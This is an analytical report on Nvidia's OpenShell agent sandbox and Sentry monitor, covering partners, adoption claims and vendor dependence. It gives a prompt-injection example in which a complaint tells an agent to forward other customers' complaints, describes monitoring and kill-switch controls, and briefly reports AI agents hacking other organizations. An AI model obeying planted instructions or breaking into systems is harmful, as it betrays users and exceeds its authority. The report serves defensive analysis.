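Nvidia gives OpenShell away, so it benefits indirectly. Few companies look for an agent runtime, but many already buy SAP, Salesforce or ServiceNow, and each of these products can bring OpenShell to customers who have never heard of it. SAP and Red Hat also improve OpenShell's code. Products that use OpenShell can adopt other Nvidia technology too. Arc, for instance, uses Nvidia's NeMo Switchyard, which sends simple questions to small, cheap models and harder ones to larger models. Nvidia also advertises that OpenShell slows agents down very little on its Vera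 processors.

Business software companies might hesitate to make a component central to their products if one supplier could change it at will. In November Nvidia said it was contributing OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The organizations that build OpenShell into their products will govern it there, according to *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026). SAP and ServiceNow could then have a say in its development, which makes it safer for them to depend on it.

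Nvidia would earn money directly from the hardware. Sentry needs the BlueField chip, but Anthropic is the only one of the eleven companies for which Nvidia has specifically described a connection to that chip.

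## Security, infrastructure and industrial companies: what they add

A company that buys an agent from Anthropic or SAP still needs servers to run it on and a way to notice when it goes wrong. Other Nvidia partners sell those servers and monitoring tools, and a few make industrial equipment and robots that agents may eventually control. The security companies have the most to add to OpenShell, because it can identify where a request is going but not who wanted it sent or whether the text behind it was written to trick the agent. According to dig.watch, Nvidia was already integrating security partners with OpenShell in March.

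### Okta: whom an agent works for

SAP's engineers are working within OpenShell to connect its policies to the people agents act for. An identity company can work on the same connection from outside OpenShell.

The retailer might have a refund service that two of its agents are allowed to use. One works for the head of customer service, who can refund up to $500, and the other works for a temporary employee who can't refund anything. Each agent requests a $200 refund. The supervisor lets both requests through because the same program is sending the same kind of request to the same permitted address.

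Okta sells software that manages companies' logins. An identity product like this would give each agent its own account and a short-lived credential recording who assigned the task and how much of that person's authority the agent has. The refund service could then accept a request from the department head's agent and refuse one from the temp's agent. If the retailer suspended the department head's account at noon, her agent would lose its access too, without anyone editing the OpenShell policy. If her agent started a helper, the helper's credential could carry the same limit or a lower one.

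The supervisor already replaces a placeholder with the real password as a request leaves, so it could presumably attach such a credential at the same point. Nvidia's design allows for this. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) treats these controls as the main news of the launch, and Abinaya reports that a BlueField-4 chip between the agent and the model can verify the agent's delegated identity. But a chip can only verify an identity that another system has issued, and many companies already keep their employees' accounts with a specialist such as Okta.

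Okta may not have built any of this for OpenShell. Its better-documented work on agents is its own project, the Blueprint Alliance with CrowdStrike and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which has a similar aim to Nvidia's. The alliance combines identity signals with runtime controls from several vendors, according to Anthony (2026), in *Okta builds shared architecture for agent runtime security*. For example, if CrowdStrike found malware on the department head's laptop, Okta could cut off the agents acting in her name.

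Nvidia says contributors to the Open Secure AI Alliance are building open defenses for agents, from identity to isolation. Okta's business is identity, and Palo Alto Networks, best known for firewalls, has long sold ways to isolate parts of a network. It is unclear whether either company has contributed open-source code to OpenShell itself.

### CrowdStrike: ending a task midway

When an agent makes a forbidden request, OpenShell refuses it and the agent keeps running. That is fine if the agent made a mistake, but a hijacked agent will try something else.

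CrowdStrike, which sells intrusion-detection software, has a more drastic tool called AI Kill Switch. According to Hart (2026), in *Groq 3 LPX Cuts AI Threat Detection 20x Faster*, CrowdStrike has extended it to OpenShell, where it ends a rogue agent partway through a task without halting the work that depends on that agent. Keeping the dependent work going is the hard part. If the retailer's inventory system waits every Monday for the report on late orders, and CrowdStrike kills the reporting agent, the inventory system needs a rule for whether to use last week's figures or wait for a person. How well this works presumably depends on how the customer has set up the rest of the process.

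An automatic switch makes sense because attackers move fast. Hart gives 27 seconds as the fastest observed "breakout", the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. Few human analysts could read an alert and act on it in that time.

Nvidia announced in June that CrowdStrike also uses its Nemotron models in agents that find and fix vulnerabilities and bad settings. That work doesn't involve Nvidia's sandbox, OpenShell. In December Nvidia listed CrowdStrike among OpenShell's adopters, probably referring to the kill switch.

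### Cloudflare and models that check what an agent reads

CrowdStrike counted more than 90 organizations where attackers exploited generative AI tools in 2025, Hart reports. The attackers planted malicious prompts and used them to steal credentials and cryptocurrency.

Agents are exposed to this because they read text from strangers. A customer could write to the retailer about a late parcel and add that the assistant handling the complaint should forward the last ten complaints to a certain address. The agent is allowed to read complaints, and if it is also allowed to send email, OpenShell has no rule that would stop it from forwarding them. A security product can help by scanning the complaint and detecting an instruction that doesn't belong in it.

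Nvidia (2026) describes a system of this kind in a technical post and calls it an "agent watchdog", a term close to the one it uses for Sentry. Its components include OpenShell and a model that checks what users write, what the agent sends to an outside model, what that model returns, and each tool call before it runs.

Nvidia suggests using decision models for these checks. A decision model reads the text and returns a single verdict with probabilities, such as a 97% chance that the complaint contains a planted instruction, whereas an ordinary language model writes its answer piece by piece. The retailer would choose the probability at which to block a complaint. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also hold up more honest complaints.

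Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects and speeds up websites, has open-sourced a decision model called Clef. It is the easiest of the security companies' contributions for an outsider to examine, because anyone can download it and try their own attacks on it. A company could also use Clef to check agents that run in other sandboxes.

### Nvidia's figure of 20 times faster

Nvidia estimates that thorough checking could take tens or even hundreds of decisions in a single agent session. If a session needed 100 checks in a row, they would add 20 seconds at 200 milliseconds each, or one second at 10 milliseconds each.

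Groq 3 LPX is Nvidia's rack of chips for running trained models quickly. It entered full production in August (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*). On 1 December, Nvidia said that six security companies had run their agent safety and security models up to 20 times faster on LPX than on existing systems. The companies are CrowdStrike, Cisco, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and TrendAI, Trend Micro's unit for business customers.

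The figure compares how long decision models take to reach a verdict on LPX and on "common hardware setups used in the cybersecurity industry". Nvidia, which sells LPX, made the measurements.

Nvidia's post also includes results for individual models, in a summary that its Nemotron model generated and that Nvidia warns may be incomplete. With Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, the median decision was 11 times faster. The speedup was about 17-fold for ModernBERT, a much smaller model, and about 30-fold for Clef on long inputs. Oddly, the Clef result exceeds Nvidia's own headline figure of "up to 20x", which may be based on a different measure or set of tests.

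The summary also gives Gemma's 95th-percentile decision time, within which 95% of decisions finish, and it fell 26-fold. In a session with 100 checks, about five will take longer than the 95th percentile, and the agent has to wait for those too. On LPX, the 95th percentile is within 2% of the median. Nvidia attributes this to its compiler, which schedules the work on the rack's 256 chips in advance.

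The extra speed does not by itself make a verdict more accurate. A security company could use it to run a larger model in the time a small one used to take. The larger model might well catch more attacks, but that would need separate testing. Customers would also want to know what a 256-chip rack costs compared with the hardware it replaces.

The six companies also may not be running their products on LPX yet. Hart's headline applies the figure to threat detection as a whole, but Hart reports in the article that CrowdStrike is still evaluating LPX, following tests by Nvidia. CrowdStrike would use it to speed up SafeMind, the models in its Falcon Guardian product. Nvidia links to a Fortinet post on how that company "plans" to use LPX for checks that can stop traffic as it passes and for the staff who investigate alerts. In its summary of the announcement, Nvidia credits Palo Alto Networks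 and TrendAI only with the speedup.

### Microsoft, Red Hat and Canonical: OpenShell on ordinary machines

OpenShell enforces its limits through the kernel. Most companies get their kernel and its security fixes from their operating system supplier. If that supplier also delivers OpenShell, a company can install and update it like any other part of the system.

Canonical publishes Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. In June Nvidia said that Canonical would integrate OpenShell with Ubuntu through supported snaps and rocks. A snap is an application package that updates itself, and a rock is a container image, a bundle of software ready to run on a server. The support is probably what matters most to customers, since many companies don't allow unsupported software on their servers. It is unclear how much of the integration Canonical has delivered.

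Red Hat was further along. Nvidia said in the same release that Red Hat was already integrating OpenShell into its AI platform and making key contributions to the open-source project. Those contributions go into the shared code, so they also reach companies that buy nothing from Red Hat. In the experiment with Anthropic's worker, Red Hat's engineers ran OpenShell in a realistic setup, and there is no public record of most partners doing as much.

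Microsoft has the harder job, because OpenShell's sandbox relies on Linux. Microsoft is adding its own controls on agents to Windows, and OpenShell would add policies on top, including one that decides which model receives a question. If an employee asked an agent to compare two colleagues' salaries, OpenShell could send the question to a model on the employee's own computer, while sending questions about public holidays to a model in the cloud. The test version of Perplexity's Windows app should show roughly how far the work on Windows has come.

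By October, both Microsoft and Red Hat had published details of templates for using OpenShell with their own products, according to LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026). The French trade publication welcomed the familiar components in Nvidia's reference architecture but thought the cost and the effort of managing it looked high.

 

Someone has to write a policy for each agent, answer its requests for new permissions and read the logs. A template helps mainly with writing the policy.

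The companies that build on OpenShell can now collaborate through a neutral foundation. CNCF (2026), the foundation to which Nvidia gave the code in November, accepted OpenShell as a "Sandbox" project, a term unrelated to sandboxes for agents. Sandbox is the foundation's entry level for young projects, so acceptance is not evidence of wide use.

### Server makers and cloud companies

In December Nvidia named Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo as suppliers of systems based on its new Vera RTX PRO Server. Agents would use this server to run their tools, such as a program that sorts millions of orders. Nvidia says that tools written for its CUDA-X software run up to 200 times faster there than on servers with only x86 processors. This speed does not make agents safer, and Nvidia does not connect the server to OpenShell or Sentry in its summary.

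Sentry makes server makers more important to safety because it is a reference design, and most customers will get it only if somebody sells them a server with a BlueField-4 chip in the right place. Some suppliers had a head start. In May, four months before the launch, Nvidia (2026) said that storage, security and system partners were building platforms on Vera BlueField-4 STX, a system based on the same chip. Nvidia also announced security features for STX that control access to files, isolate parts of the network and make agents' behavior visible.

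The cloud companies' role is less clear. Google leads Agent Substrate, an open-source framework for running long-lived agents on Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage software across large numbers of servers. According to Barkley, Nvidia is contributing to that project, so in this case Nvidia is helping Google. AWS is working on agent security with Okta, but this is not evidence that AWS uses OpenShell.

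### Engineering, factories and robots

Nvidia has named several industrial companies that use OpenShell. The details for the first four companies in the table come from its June release, and those for the last two come from its December release.

| Company | Agent or product | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | ChipStack AI Super Agent, which designs and checks chips | Using OpenShell; Nvidia is the first customer for checking chip designs |
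| Dassault Systèmes | 3DEXPERIENCE agents for design, simulation and manufacturing | Turning them into a product with OpenShell |
| Siemens | Fuse EDA AI Agent, for designing chips and circuit boards | Integrating OpenShell |
| Foxconn | MoMClaw, a factory operations agent | Building it with OpenShell's controls |
| Rockwell Automation | None named | Adopted OpenShell |
| Skild AI | None named | Adopted OpenShell |

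Most of these agents don't control machines directly. If Cadence's agent makes a mistake in a chip design, engineers have a chance to find it in simulation before the chip is made. Foxconn's agent is more closely connected to machines, because it reads data from them and from sensors on the factory floor. But Nvidia describes its output as insights and action plans, which suggests that people still carry out the plans.

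Rockwell Automation sells the controllers that run production lines, and Skild AI develops software that controls robots. Both could let agents act directly on the physical world, but they could also be using OpenShell for lower-risk work, such as an agent that writes code for engineers to review.

Energy companies are harder to confirm. Abinaya counts energy providers among the platform's supporters but names none. Schneider Electric, Siemens Energy, Hitachi Energy and ABB appear in automatic tags on the web page of *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Put Guardrails Around Autonomous AI* (Bosch, 2026). Those tags are next to lists of job titles and buying interests, so they seem to describe the readers the publisher wants to reach. They are not evidence that any of the four companies works with the platform.

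ABB works with Nvidia on other projects. It has announced that it is integrating Nvidia's DSX blueprint for AI infrastructure, and tEDmag's *ABB Robotics Partners With NVIDIA to Deploy Physical AI* lists ABB's robotics business among the companies building on Nvidia's robot technology. The Siemens in the table is a separate company from Siemens Energy. An energy provider could also support the platform because it sells power to data centers, without giving agents any access to the grid.

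Nvidia's December summary lists no banks or insurers among the adopters. The closest is EY, an accounting firm with financial clients.

### Why limits matter more near machines

The retailer can restore a database from a backup after an agent deletes the wrong orders. But if the same agent could also start the conveyor belts in the warehouse, a single bad request might hurt someone before any person had seen it, and the retailer couldn't undo the injury.

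Whether a physical command is safe also depends on the circumstances. Starting a conveyor is routine, but it is dangerous when a technician has reached inside to clear a jam. An engineer at a power company might open a circuit breaker to isolate a fault, but the same command at another time could cut power to a hospital. OpenShell can restrict which equipment an agent may contact and what kind of request it may send. It can't detect the technician without sensor data, so the conveyor still needs its own guard that stops the belt when somebody opens the cover.

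Industrial equipment also often uses its own protocols, so a factory might need to add a web interface before OpenShell could let an agent read a temperature but not change it.

Stopping the agent may not be enough either when it controls a machine. If Sentry quarantines an agent that is steering a robot arm, or CrowdStrike's kill switch stops it, the arm may still be holding a heavy load. Engineers deal with this by designing the machine to enter a safe state by itself when commands stop arriving, for example by lowering the load and locking the joints.

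Nvidia handles this side of safety in a separate product line, Halos for Robotics. Nvidia says six outside organizations, including TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, recognize its Halos inspection lab as part of their certification process. A company like Skild AI would probably need both OpenShell, to limit which robots an agent can command, and a system like Halos, to keep each robot safe when a permitted command is a bad one.

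## What "more than 100 companies" counts

Nvidia's figure of more than 100 organizations includes some partners whose work it has described in detail, others whose work it has described only with the word "adopted", and dozens of organizations that its launch announcement did not name.

### How the claim changes with the verb

Mascellino writes that the organizations are "working with" the platform. In a long paraphrase of Nvidia's press release, the Russian trade site ServerNews writes that Nvidia counts organizations that use the platform's technologies, which could mean any one of them. *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (Gibson, 2026) repeats Nvidia's point that organizations can deploy elements of the platform as they need them. One element, DOCA, is years older than the platform.

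Nvidia has named JPMorgan Chase, the American bank, as a partner without describing its role, so what the bank appears to do depends on the wording of each report. If the bank is "working with" the platform, one team may be trying out OpenShell on a single server. If it "backs" the initiative, as Abinaya writes, it may only have agreed to let Nvidia use its name. Daws (2026), in *NVIDIA and over 100 partners launch open AI agent safety platform*, writes that Nvidia launched the platform "along with over 100 partners", and Kanchwala's article has a similar phrase. That wording would make the bank one of the platform's makers and presumably give it some responsibility for whether the platform works.

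Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) has the strongest wording. It states that more than 100 companies "are using the system at its launch", gives JPMorgan Chase as an example, and describes the system as OpenShell plus Sentry. Taken literally, this means the bank had agents running under both on 28 September, when Sentry was still a published plan.

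ServerNews doesn't name JPMorgan Chase as a user. It puts the bank in a separate list of companies working with Nvidia to make AI safer. The Associated Press may have merged the two lists, or Nvidia may have told reporters more at its briefing.

Huang's statement in the release suggests an even looser kind of involvement. In Gibson's text, he says the platform "brings together industry, researchers and public-sector organizations" to share best practices and agree on methods of evaluation, which an organization could do without installing anything. None of the partners in ServerNews's account is a public body.

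Nvidia also published a chart of logos, which Abinaya captions as companies that "support" the platform, from application developers to energy providers. The logos don't show what work each company does, so the two lists in ServerNews's account are more useful. One has 18 names and the other 22, with ten in common, so together they name 30 organizations.

### Sorting the 30 names

The table sorts those 30 by the most that any source had described them doing by early December 2026.

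| Level | What puts a company here | Companies | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named only | Nvidia lists it, or says it "adopted" OpenShell, without describing a product or project | Accenture, Armadin, Cognition, Deloitte, EY, Figure, Irregular, JPMorgan Chase, OpenClaw, Palantir, Synopsys | 11 |
| Supplying parts or tools | It offers servers, models or software that might help someone run agents safely, with no described connection to OpenShell | Cisco, Dell, HPE, Hugging Face, IBM, Palo Alto Networks | 6 |
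| Building a connection | It is linking a product to OpenShell, or has linked one | Anthropic, CrowdStrike, Dassault Systèmes, Microsoft, Perplexity, Salesforce, SAP, Scale AI, Siemens | 9 |
| Shipping OpenShell | It has OpenShell inside a product or service that people use | Cadence, Red Hat, ServiceNow, SpaceXAI | 4 |
| Running OpenShell and Sentry | It runs its agents under both parts of the platform | None | 0 |

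Of the "more than 100" companies Nvidia counts, 13 have a described use of the platform: they are building a connection or shipping OpenShell. The other 87 or more have no described use. Nvidia named 17 of them and did not name the remaining 70 or more.

The four companies in the "shipping" row are there on a generous reading:

- Cadence has a working product, but the only customer Nvidia mentioned for it is Nvidia.
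- Red Hat, according to Nvidia, uses OpenShell and DOCA in a joint product called Red Hat AI Factory with NVIDIA. Red Hat itself has described building OpenShell into its AI platform as a plan.
- ServiceNow had secured its desktop agent with OpenShell by June, according to GamesBeat's *Enterprise software companies partner to use Nvidia Agent Toolkit*, but may not have delivered it to all its customers.
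- SpaceXAI is there on Nvidia's word alone.

A stricter reader could move all four down a row. The total would still be 13, but no company would then clearly have OpenShell in a product on the market.

Counting the suppliers is also debatable. Three of them are in that row partly for tools that Nvidia describes in its post on the Open Secure AI Alliance. HPE contributes to SPIFFE/SPIRE, a set of standards and methods that lets an agent prove its identity cryptographically. Hugging Face offers Safetensors, a file format for AI models that can't carry hidden code. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have Lightwell, which provides digitally signed patches for open-source software. These tools are useful without OpenShell, and Nvidia doesn't say that anyone has connected them to it.

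Some companies outside the 30 have described uses too. Canonical and Foxconn were working with OpenShell in June. Trend Micro writes that its TrendAI unit is integrating with OpenShell to give companies oversight of their agents and enforce rules while the agents run. If all three are among the organizations that Nvidia counted but didn't name, the number of organizations with described uses rises to 16, leaving more than 84 without one.

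### Why the top level is empty

Nobody could have bought the whole platform in September. Sentry has no release date, so it is also unclear when a company could reach the top level, unless Nvidia gives some partners early copies. The zero therefore reflects Nvidia's schedule and is weak evidence about demand.

Scale AI, which sells data and software for building AI systems, may be the closest. According to ServerNews, it uses the platform's reference design to build agent systems for companies and governments, and is adding the design to the agent infrastructure in its Scale GenAI products. The design includes Sentry, so Scale AI might be preparing for the full combination, or it might be following only the OpenShell half for now.

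Red Hat's and Anthropic's work with Nvidia also extends beyond OpenShell. Red Hat uses DOCA, the software Nvidia built Sentry on, and Anthropic's announced integration includes the BlueField chip. Neither is the same as running Sentry, because a company can use BlueField to manage ordinary network traffic without monitoring agents.

### How the group grew from March to December

Most of the 30 names had already appeared in Nvidia's earlier announcements, though those announcements asked different things of the companies.

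| Date in 2026 | Group | Size | Also among the 30 September names |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Companies that would use the Agent Toolkit | 17 | 11 |
| June | Companies with described OpenShell work | At least 9 | 7 |
| July | Open Secure AI Alliance at its launch | 37 | At least 14 |
| October | The alliance's expanded list | 121 | 20 |
| December | Adopters of OpenShell | At least 10 | 6 |

The Agent Toolkit was Nvidia's open-source package for building agents, with models, a runtime and security software. In March, VentureBeat listed 17 companies that "will use it", and described them as agreeing to build their next generation of AI products on a foundation that Nvidia designs and maintains. This was a statement of intent, and a company could later use the toolkit's models without using its sandbox. Palantir and CrowdStrike were both on the list, and the work Nvidia described for them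 in June involved Nvidia's models.

In June Nvidia was more specific and described work with OpenShell itself at Canonical, Red Hat, Microsoft, SAP, ServiceNow, Cadence, Dassault Systèmes, Siemens and Foxconn.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, launched on 27 July, was a different kind of group, whose members had no common product to adopt. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that much of the alliance's effort would go into finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities in AI products. Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) counts 37 inaugural partners and notes that the alliance had not announced an integrated platform, a reference architecture or a release schedule.

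Members also put their names to a political argument. In its post on the alliance, Nvidia asks regulators to treat open models as defensive assets and warns against blanket restrictions on the most advanced ones. At the time, the Trump administration was considering whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that many such initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments legislate. A company could join for that reason without ever using OpenShell.

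On 4 August, eight days after the alliance's launch, SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that membership had more than tripled. Hardly any company could plan, build and test security software in eight days, so most of the new members must have joined on the basis of existing work or good intentions.

The alliance proposed its SAFE guidelines at the same time, at the Black Hat security conference. *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026) describes SAFE as a framework for companies that want to deploy AI more safely, and reports that the alliance introduced open tools for securing agents alongside it. Endorsing guidelines has some value, but it takes much less work than building a product around a sandbox.

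By October, Nvidia's list of alliance members had 121 names besides its own. Nvidia calls all of them "inaugural partners", although most joined after the launch.

Nvidia can't have simply reused this membership list for its September figure, although the totals are close, because ten of the 30 companies it named in September are not on the alliance's list. The other 20 are members, so the overlap might still be large. But companies tend to name their best-known partners in press releases, so the share of alliance members may be different among the 70 or more companies that Nvidia didn't name.

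Dassault Systèmes is not in the alliance but was on the March and June lists. Counting it, 21 of the 30 names had appeared before. The nine new ones are Accenture, Anthropic, Armadin, Deloitte, EY, Figure, Irregular, JPMorgan Chase and Scale AI.

The newcomers broadened the group to include a bank, a maker of humanoid robots and three large technology consulting firms. Of these newcomers, only Anthropic and Scale AI have a described use of the platform. The other seven are in the "named only" row. Most of what is known about work with OpenShell concerns companies that were already Nvidia's partners in the spring.

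The December list is narrower than September's. Nvidia presented it as an announcement with American technology leaders, so the absence of SAP, Siemens and Dassault Systèmes doesn't mean they lost interest. Nvidia also said the companies had adopted OpenShell, which is a clearer claim than saying they work with a platform whose other half is unreleased. Of the ten adopters, Databricks and Nous Research had already joined the alliance. Only Rockwell Automation and Skild AI were new to all of these lists.

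ServiceNow, CrowdStrike and Palantir appeared in Nvidia's announcements in each of these rounds. Yet after nine months, there is no public description of what Palantir does with OpenShell.

### OpenAI's absence

OpenAI is not among the 30 names, although Kanchwala reports that OpenAI and Nvidia both say OpenAI is involved. The omission is conspicuous because OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, which is on the list. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their AI systems hacked into other organizations. Of the three developers, Nvidia named only Anthropic.

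Muncaster found that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were missing from the alliance's first members in July, and none of them was on the expanded list in October. Kevin Kirkwood, the head of security at the software company Exabeam, told him that the major developers "need to be at the table". Kirkwood also wanted the industry to agree who is liable when an agent exceeds its scope, a question that neither a list of partners nor a better sandbox settles.

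A company can work on OpenShell without joining the alliance, as Anthropic does. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell access to closed models, which may make them reluctant to sign a manifesto for open ones. That wouldn't explain why OpenAI is also missing from the September announcement, which includes Anthropic. OpenAI may not have wanted to take part in a safety launch three days after saying it would pause its most advanced training, or OpenAI and Nvidia may not have agreed on anything firm enough to announce.

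Nvidia's list can include companies that have done very little, and it can also leave out real work. Because OpenShell is open source, Nvidia may not know about many of the people who use it.

### Nvidia's best reply

Nvidia could answer that an open project should attract early work of many kinds. OpenShell was six months old at the September launch and had just left preview. A security layer for agents needs companies that sell servers, manage logins, write policies and install the result for customers, and they can't all start by shipping a product.

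A lack of published detail is also weak evidence that a company isn't using the platform. Banks rarely explain how they secure their systems, and JPMorgan Chase would have good reason not to disclose the limits on its agents even if it ran thousands of them in OpenShell. The 13 described uses are therefore a minimum, and a respectable number for software this new.

This is a good defense of having a broad and unfinished group of partners, but it does little to support the claim that more than 100 companies "are using the system". Nvidia would do better to disown that wording than to benefit from it. It could also easily settle most of the uncertainty by publishing, next to each logo, which part of the platform the company uses and how far along the work is. Nvidia did something close to this in June, when it said which companies were integrating OpenShell and into what.

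## How far users of the platform depend on Nvidia

How much a company depends on Nvidia varies with the part of the platform it uses. OpenShell is free and runs on ordinary servers, so a company can adopt it without buying anything from Nvidia and can replace it later with moderate effort. Sentry needs Nvidia's BlueField-4 chip, so a company that wants both OpenShell and Sentry will probably have to buy servers built around Nvidia's hardware.

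### Four things "open" can mean

Nvidia calls the platform an "open reference system design" on its product page. "Open" could mean code that anyone may copy, rules in a format that other systems can read, decisions shared with outside contributors, or hardware from more than one maker.

OpenShell's code is open source under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable, so Nvidia could release a future version on stricter terms but couldn't withdraw the versions people already have. By 25 March, nine days after Nvidia announced OpenShell, GitHub users had made 371 copies of the code, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Making a copy takes one click, so the number is better evidence of curiosity than of serious work. Sentry appears to have a published design but no public code.

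OpenShell's rules are partly open. They are written in YAML, a plain text format that almost any program can read, and Nvidia says that a single file contains every permission a sandbox has. But the section names and their exact meanings are specific to OpenShell, so somebody would have to write a translator before another company's sandbox could enforce the retailer's file. The logs should be easier to move, because OpenShell can export them in OCSF, a shared format for security records.

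At first, Nvidia controlled all decisions about the code. In March the company owned the repository, the online folder where the code is kept. Ecosyste.ms recorded a file that assigns reviewers to parts of the code, but none that explained who governs the project. *Vouch request* shows that a user called dvavili could submit code only after another user, johntmyers, had vouched for them. Johntmyers is apparently John Myers, an Nvidia employee who co-wrote the September launch post. The rule may exist only to keep out spam and careless AI-written code, but it also let Nvidia control who could contribute.

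Companies outside Nvidia also contribute to OpenShell. Red Hat calls itself a "key contributor" and SAP's engineers work on the code, though it is unclear how much either company has written. Nvidia donated the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in November, which should give outside companies more say. Nvidia calls such foundations "critical" to the governance of open-source projects. The donation is too recent to show whether the companies that build on OpenShell can overrule Nvidia, and Nvidia's engineers presumably still know the code best.

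The platform's two parts, OpenShell and Sentry, differ most in the hardware they run on. OpenShell runs on processors from Intel, AMD and several makers of Arm chips, while Sentry runs only on one Nvidia chip. Customers may buy the server containing that chip from Dell or HPE, but they still depend on Nvidia for the chip.

### The case that users stay free

An agent that hasn't been adapted to OpenShell should be easy to move to another sandbox. Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and OpenCode all run inside OpenShell unmodified, according to *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* (Ashley, 2026), an analysis for the research and advisory firm Futurum Group. The retailer would mainly have to redo the work around the agent: the policies, the credentials and the steps for approving new permissions.

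Customers can also choose their model, since OpenShell works with both open and closed models. The retailer could switch its reporting agent from Claude to an open model on its own servers and keep most of its policy.

Users can also choose where to run the platform, including on machines with no outside connection. Nvidia promises that "no agent code or prompts leave your machine", but this holds only if the model also runs on that machine.

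In May, Nvidia's *Support Matrix*, a page of OpenShell's documentation, listed Linux on both Arm and Intel processors as supported and listed no Nvidia chip as a requirement. At the September launch, Nvidia said that OpenShell could extend to Arm and Intel systems, which understated the software's existing support.

Customers don't have to rely on Nvidia for help either, since Canonical and Red Hat are both integrating OpenShell into their own products. Having another source of help matters more than the right to copy the code. If Nvidia lost interest in OpenShell, the retailer couldn't find and fix security holes in its own copy, but Red Hat could, and its paying customers would want it to.

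### The case that users become dependent

Nvidia built Sentry on its own DOCA toolkit. AMD also sells DPUs, but a customer couldn't simply load Sentry onto one, so AMD or someone else would have to write an equivalent. Anyone may copy the idea of watching an agent from a separate chip, but for now only Nvidia has software that does this.

In the full design, Nvidia also runs OpenShell on its own Vera processors. Nvidia builds a BlueField-4 into every compute and storage system of the Vera Rubin platform, so a company that buys Vera servers for their speed gets the chip for Sentry already installed. A company that prefers Intel would have to choose and budget for the chip separately. No contract requires anyone to choose Vera, but each new server order is a little easier if Nvidia supplies everything.

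The name "OpenShell" also draws users toward Nvidia hardware because it can mean either a free program or the full design, which Nvidia now calls the "OpenShell Reference Architecture" and which uses a lot of Nvidia hardware. A manager who has heard that OpenShell is free could be surprised by the price quoted for the full design.

Futurum analysts Patience and Ashley (2026) expect users' dependence on Nvidia to grow. In *At GTC 2026, NVIDIA Stakes Its Claim on Autonomous Agent Infrastructure*, they write that Nvidia tends to establish an open foundation first and then add managed services and versions tuned to its own hardware. Their examples are CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's graphics chips; Dynamo, which spreads the work of running a model over many chips; and NIM, a set of models packaged ready to run.

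Developers became dependent on CUDA, which Nvidia gives away while keeping much of its code closed. They wrote years of software for it, and moving that software to another company's chips is now expensive. OpenShell carries less risk of this kind of dependence, since its code is public and already works on rival processors. The more likely risk is that new features arrive first, or run fastest, on Vera.

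### What two customers would have to buy

Suppose the retailer wants OpenShell alone, on the Intel servers it already owns. A bank whose agents can move money wants both layers.

| | Retailer: OpenShell alone | Bank: OpenShell and Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Its existing Intel servers | Servers with a BlueField-4; in Nvidia's design, also Vera processors |
| Free software | Linux, OpenShell, and a program such as Docker or Podman to run the sandboxes | The same |
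| Other Nvidia software | None | DOCA and Sentry |
| Network | Little change | BlueField-4 on the only path between agent and model |
| Payment to Nvidia | None | At least the chip, directly or through a server maker |
| Available in early December 2026 | Yes | No, because Sentry is unreleased |

The retailer still has to pay for a model and for staff to write policies, and it may want a support contract from Red Hat or Canonical. It should also check the age of its Linux systems. OpenShell uses a kernel feature called Landlock to restrict access to files, and in "best effort" mode it accepts whatever version the server has. An old server might therefore give weaker protection without anyone noticing. A stricter setting refuses to create the sandbox if the server lacks the required version.

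The retailer would need more Nvidia software to run a model on an Nvidia graphics chip inside the sandbox. According to Ecosyste.ms, this requires Nvidia's drivers and its Container Toolkit, and the feature was still experimental in March. Most companies that rent a model over the internet don't need the feature.

The bank's choice is harder because Sentry has no release date. It could order Vera servers now to have the right chip when Sentry is released, or wait and start with OpenShell. It would lose little by waiting, since the policies it writes for OpenShell should still be useful later.

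It is less clear whether the bank could keep its Intel servers and add a BlueField-4 to each. Nvidia offers BlueField chips in several other server lines, some with Intel processors, so the combination is physically plausible. But on its existing servers, the bank would have to block every route to the model that bypasses the chip, and keep it blocked.

The bank would also find it harder to leave once it had Sentry running. The retailer can install a different sandbox on the same machines in a few weeks, but the bank would have to give up the second layer or replace hardware, and companies normally replace servers only every few years.

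### Open standard or product launch?

In March, Ashley asked whether OpenShell would become an open standard or remain a product launch. He argued that Linux, Kubernetes and OpenTelemetry (a common way of recording what software does) became foundations of business computing because companies could adopt them without negotiating a licence and rivals could agree on them, as they never would have on one company's private product. He did not think technical superiority was the reason. OpenShell's licence gives it the same chance of wide adoption.

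Ashley thought the danger was poor execution. OpenShell would need independent security audits, examples of use in regulated industries and better tools for seeing what agents do. If it stayed at preview quality, somebody else could take the code and make their own version the standard, which would be bad for Nvidia but quite possibly fine for users.

He also saw that if companies adopt OpenShell as the standard place to run agents, Nvidia would gain control over the limits on agents that use its customers' and competitors' models. This is in tension with his point that the licence frees companies from depending on a vendor, but both can be true. A company may have the legal right to its own version and still follow Nvidia's in practice because all its suppliers support Nvidia's.

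Since March, OpenShell has moved closer to being a standard. It has left preview, Red Hat and SAP help write it, and it belongs to a foundation. There is less evidence of audits or regulated customers. Competition also limits how far Nvidia can push OpenShell's users. By the end of October, Ashley was reviewing Google's Agent Compute Engine, whose sandbox also keeps credentials out of an agent's reach.

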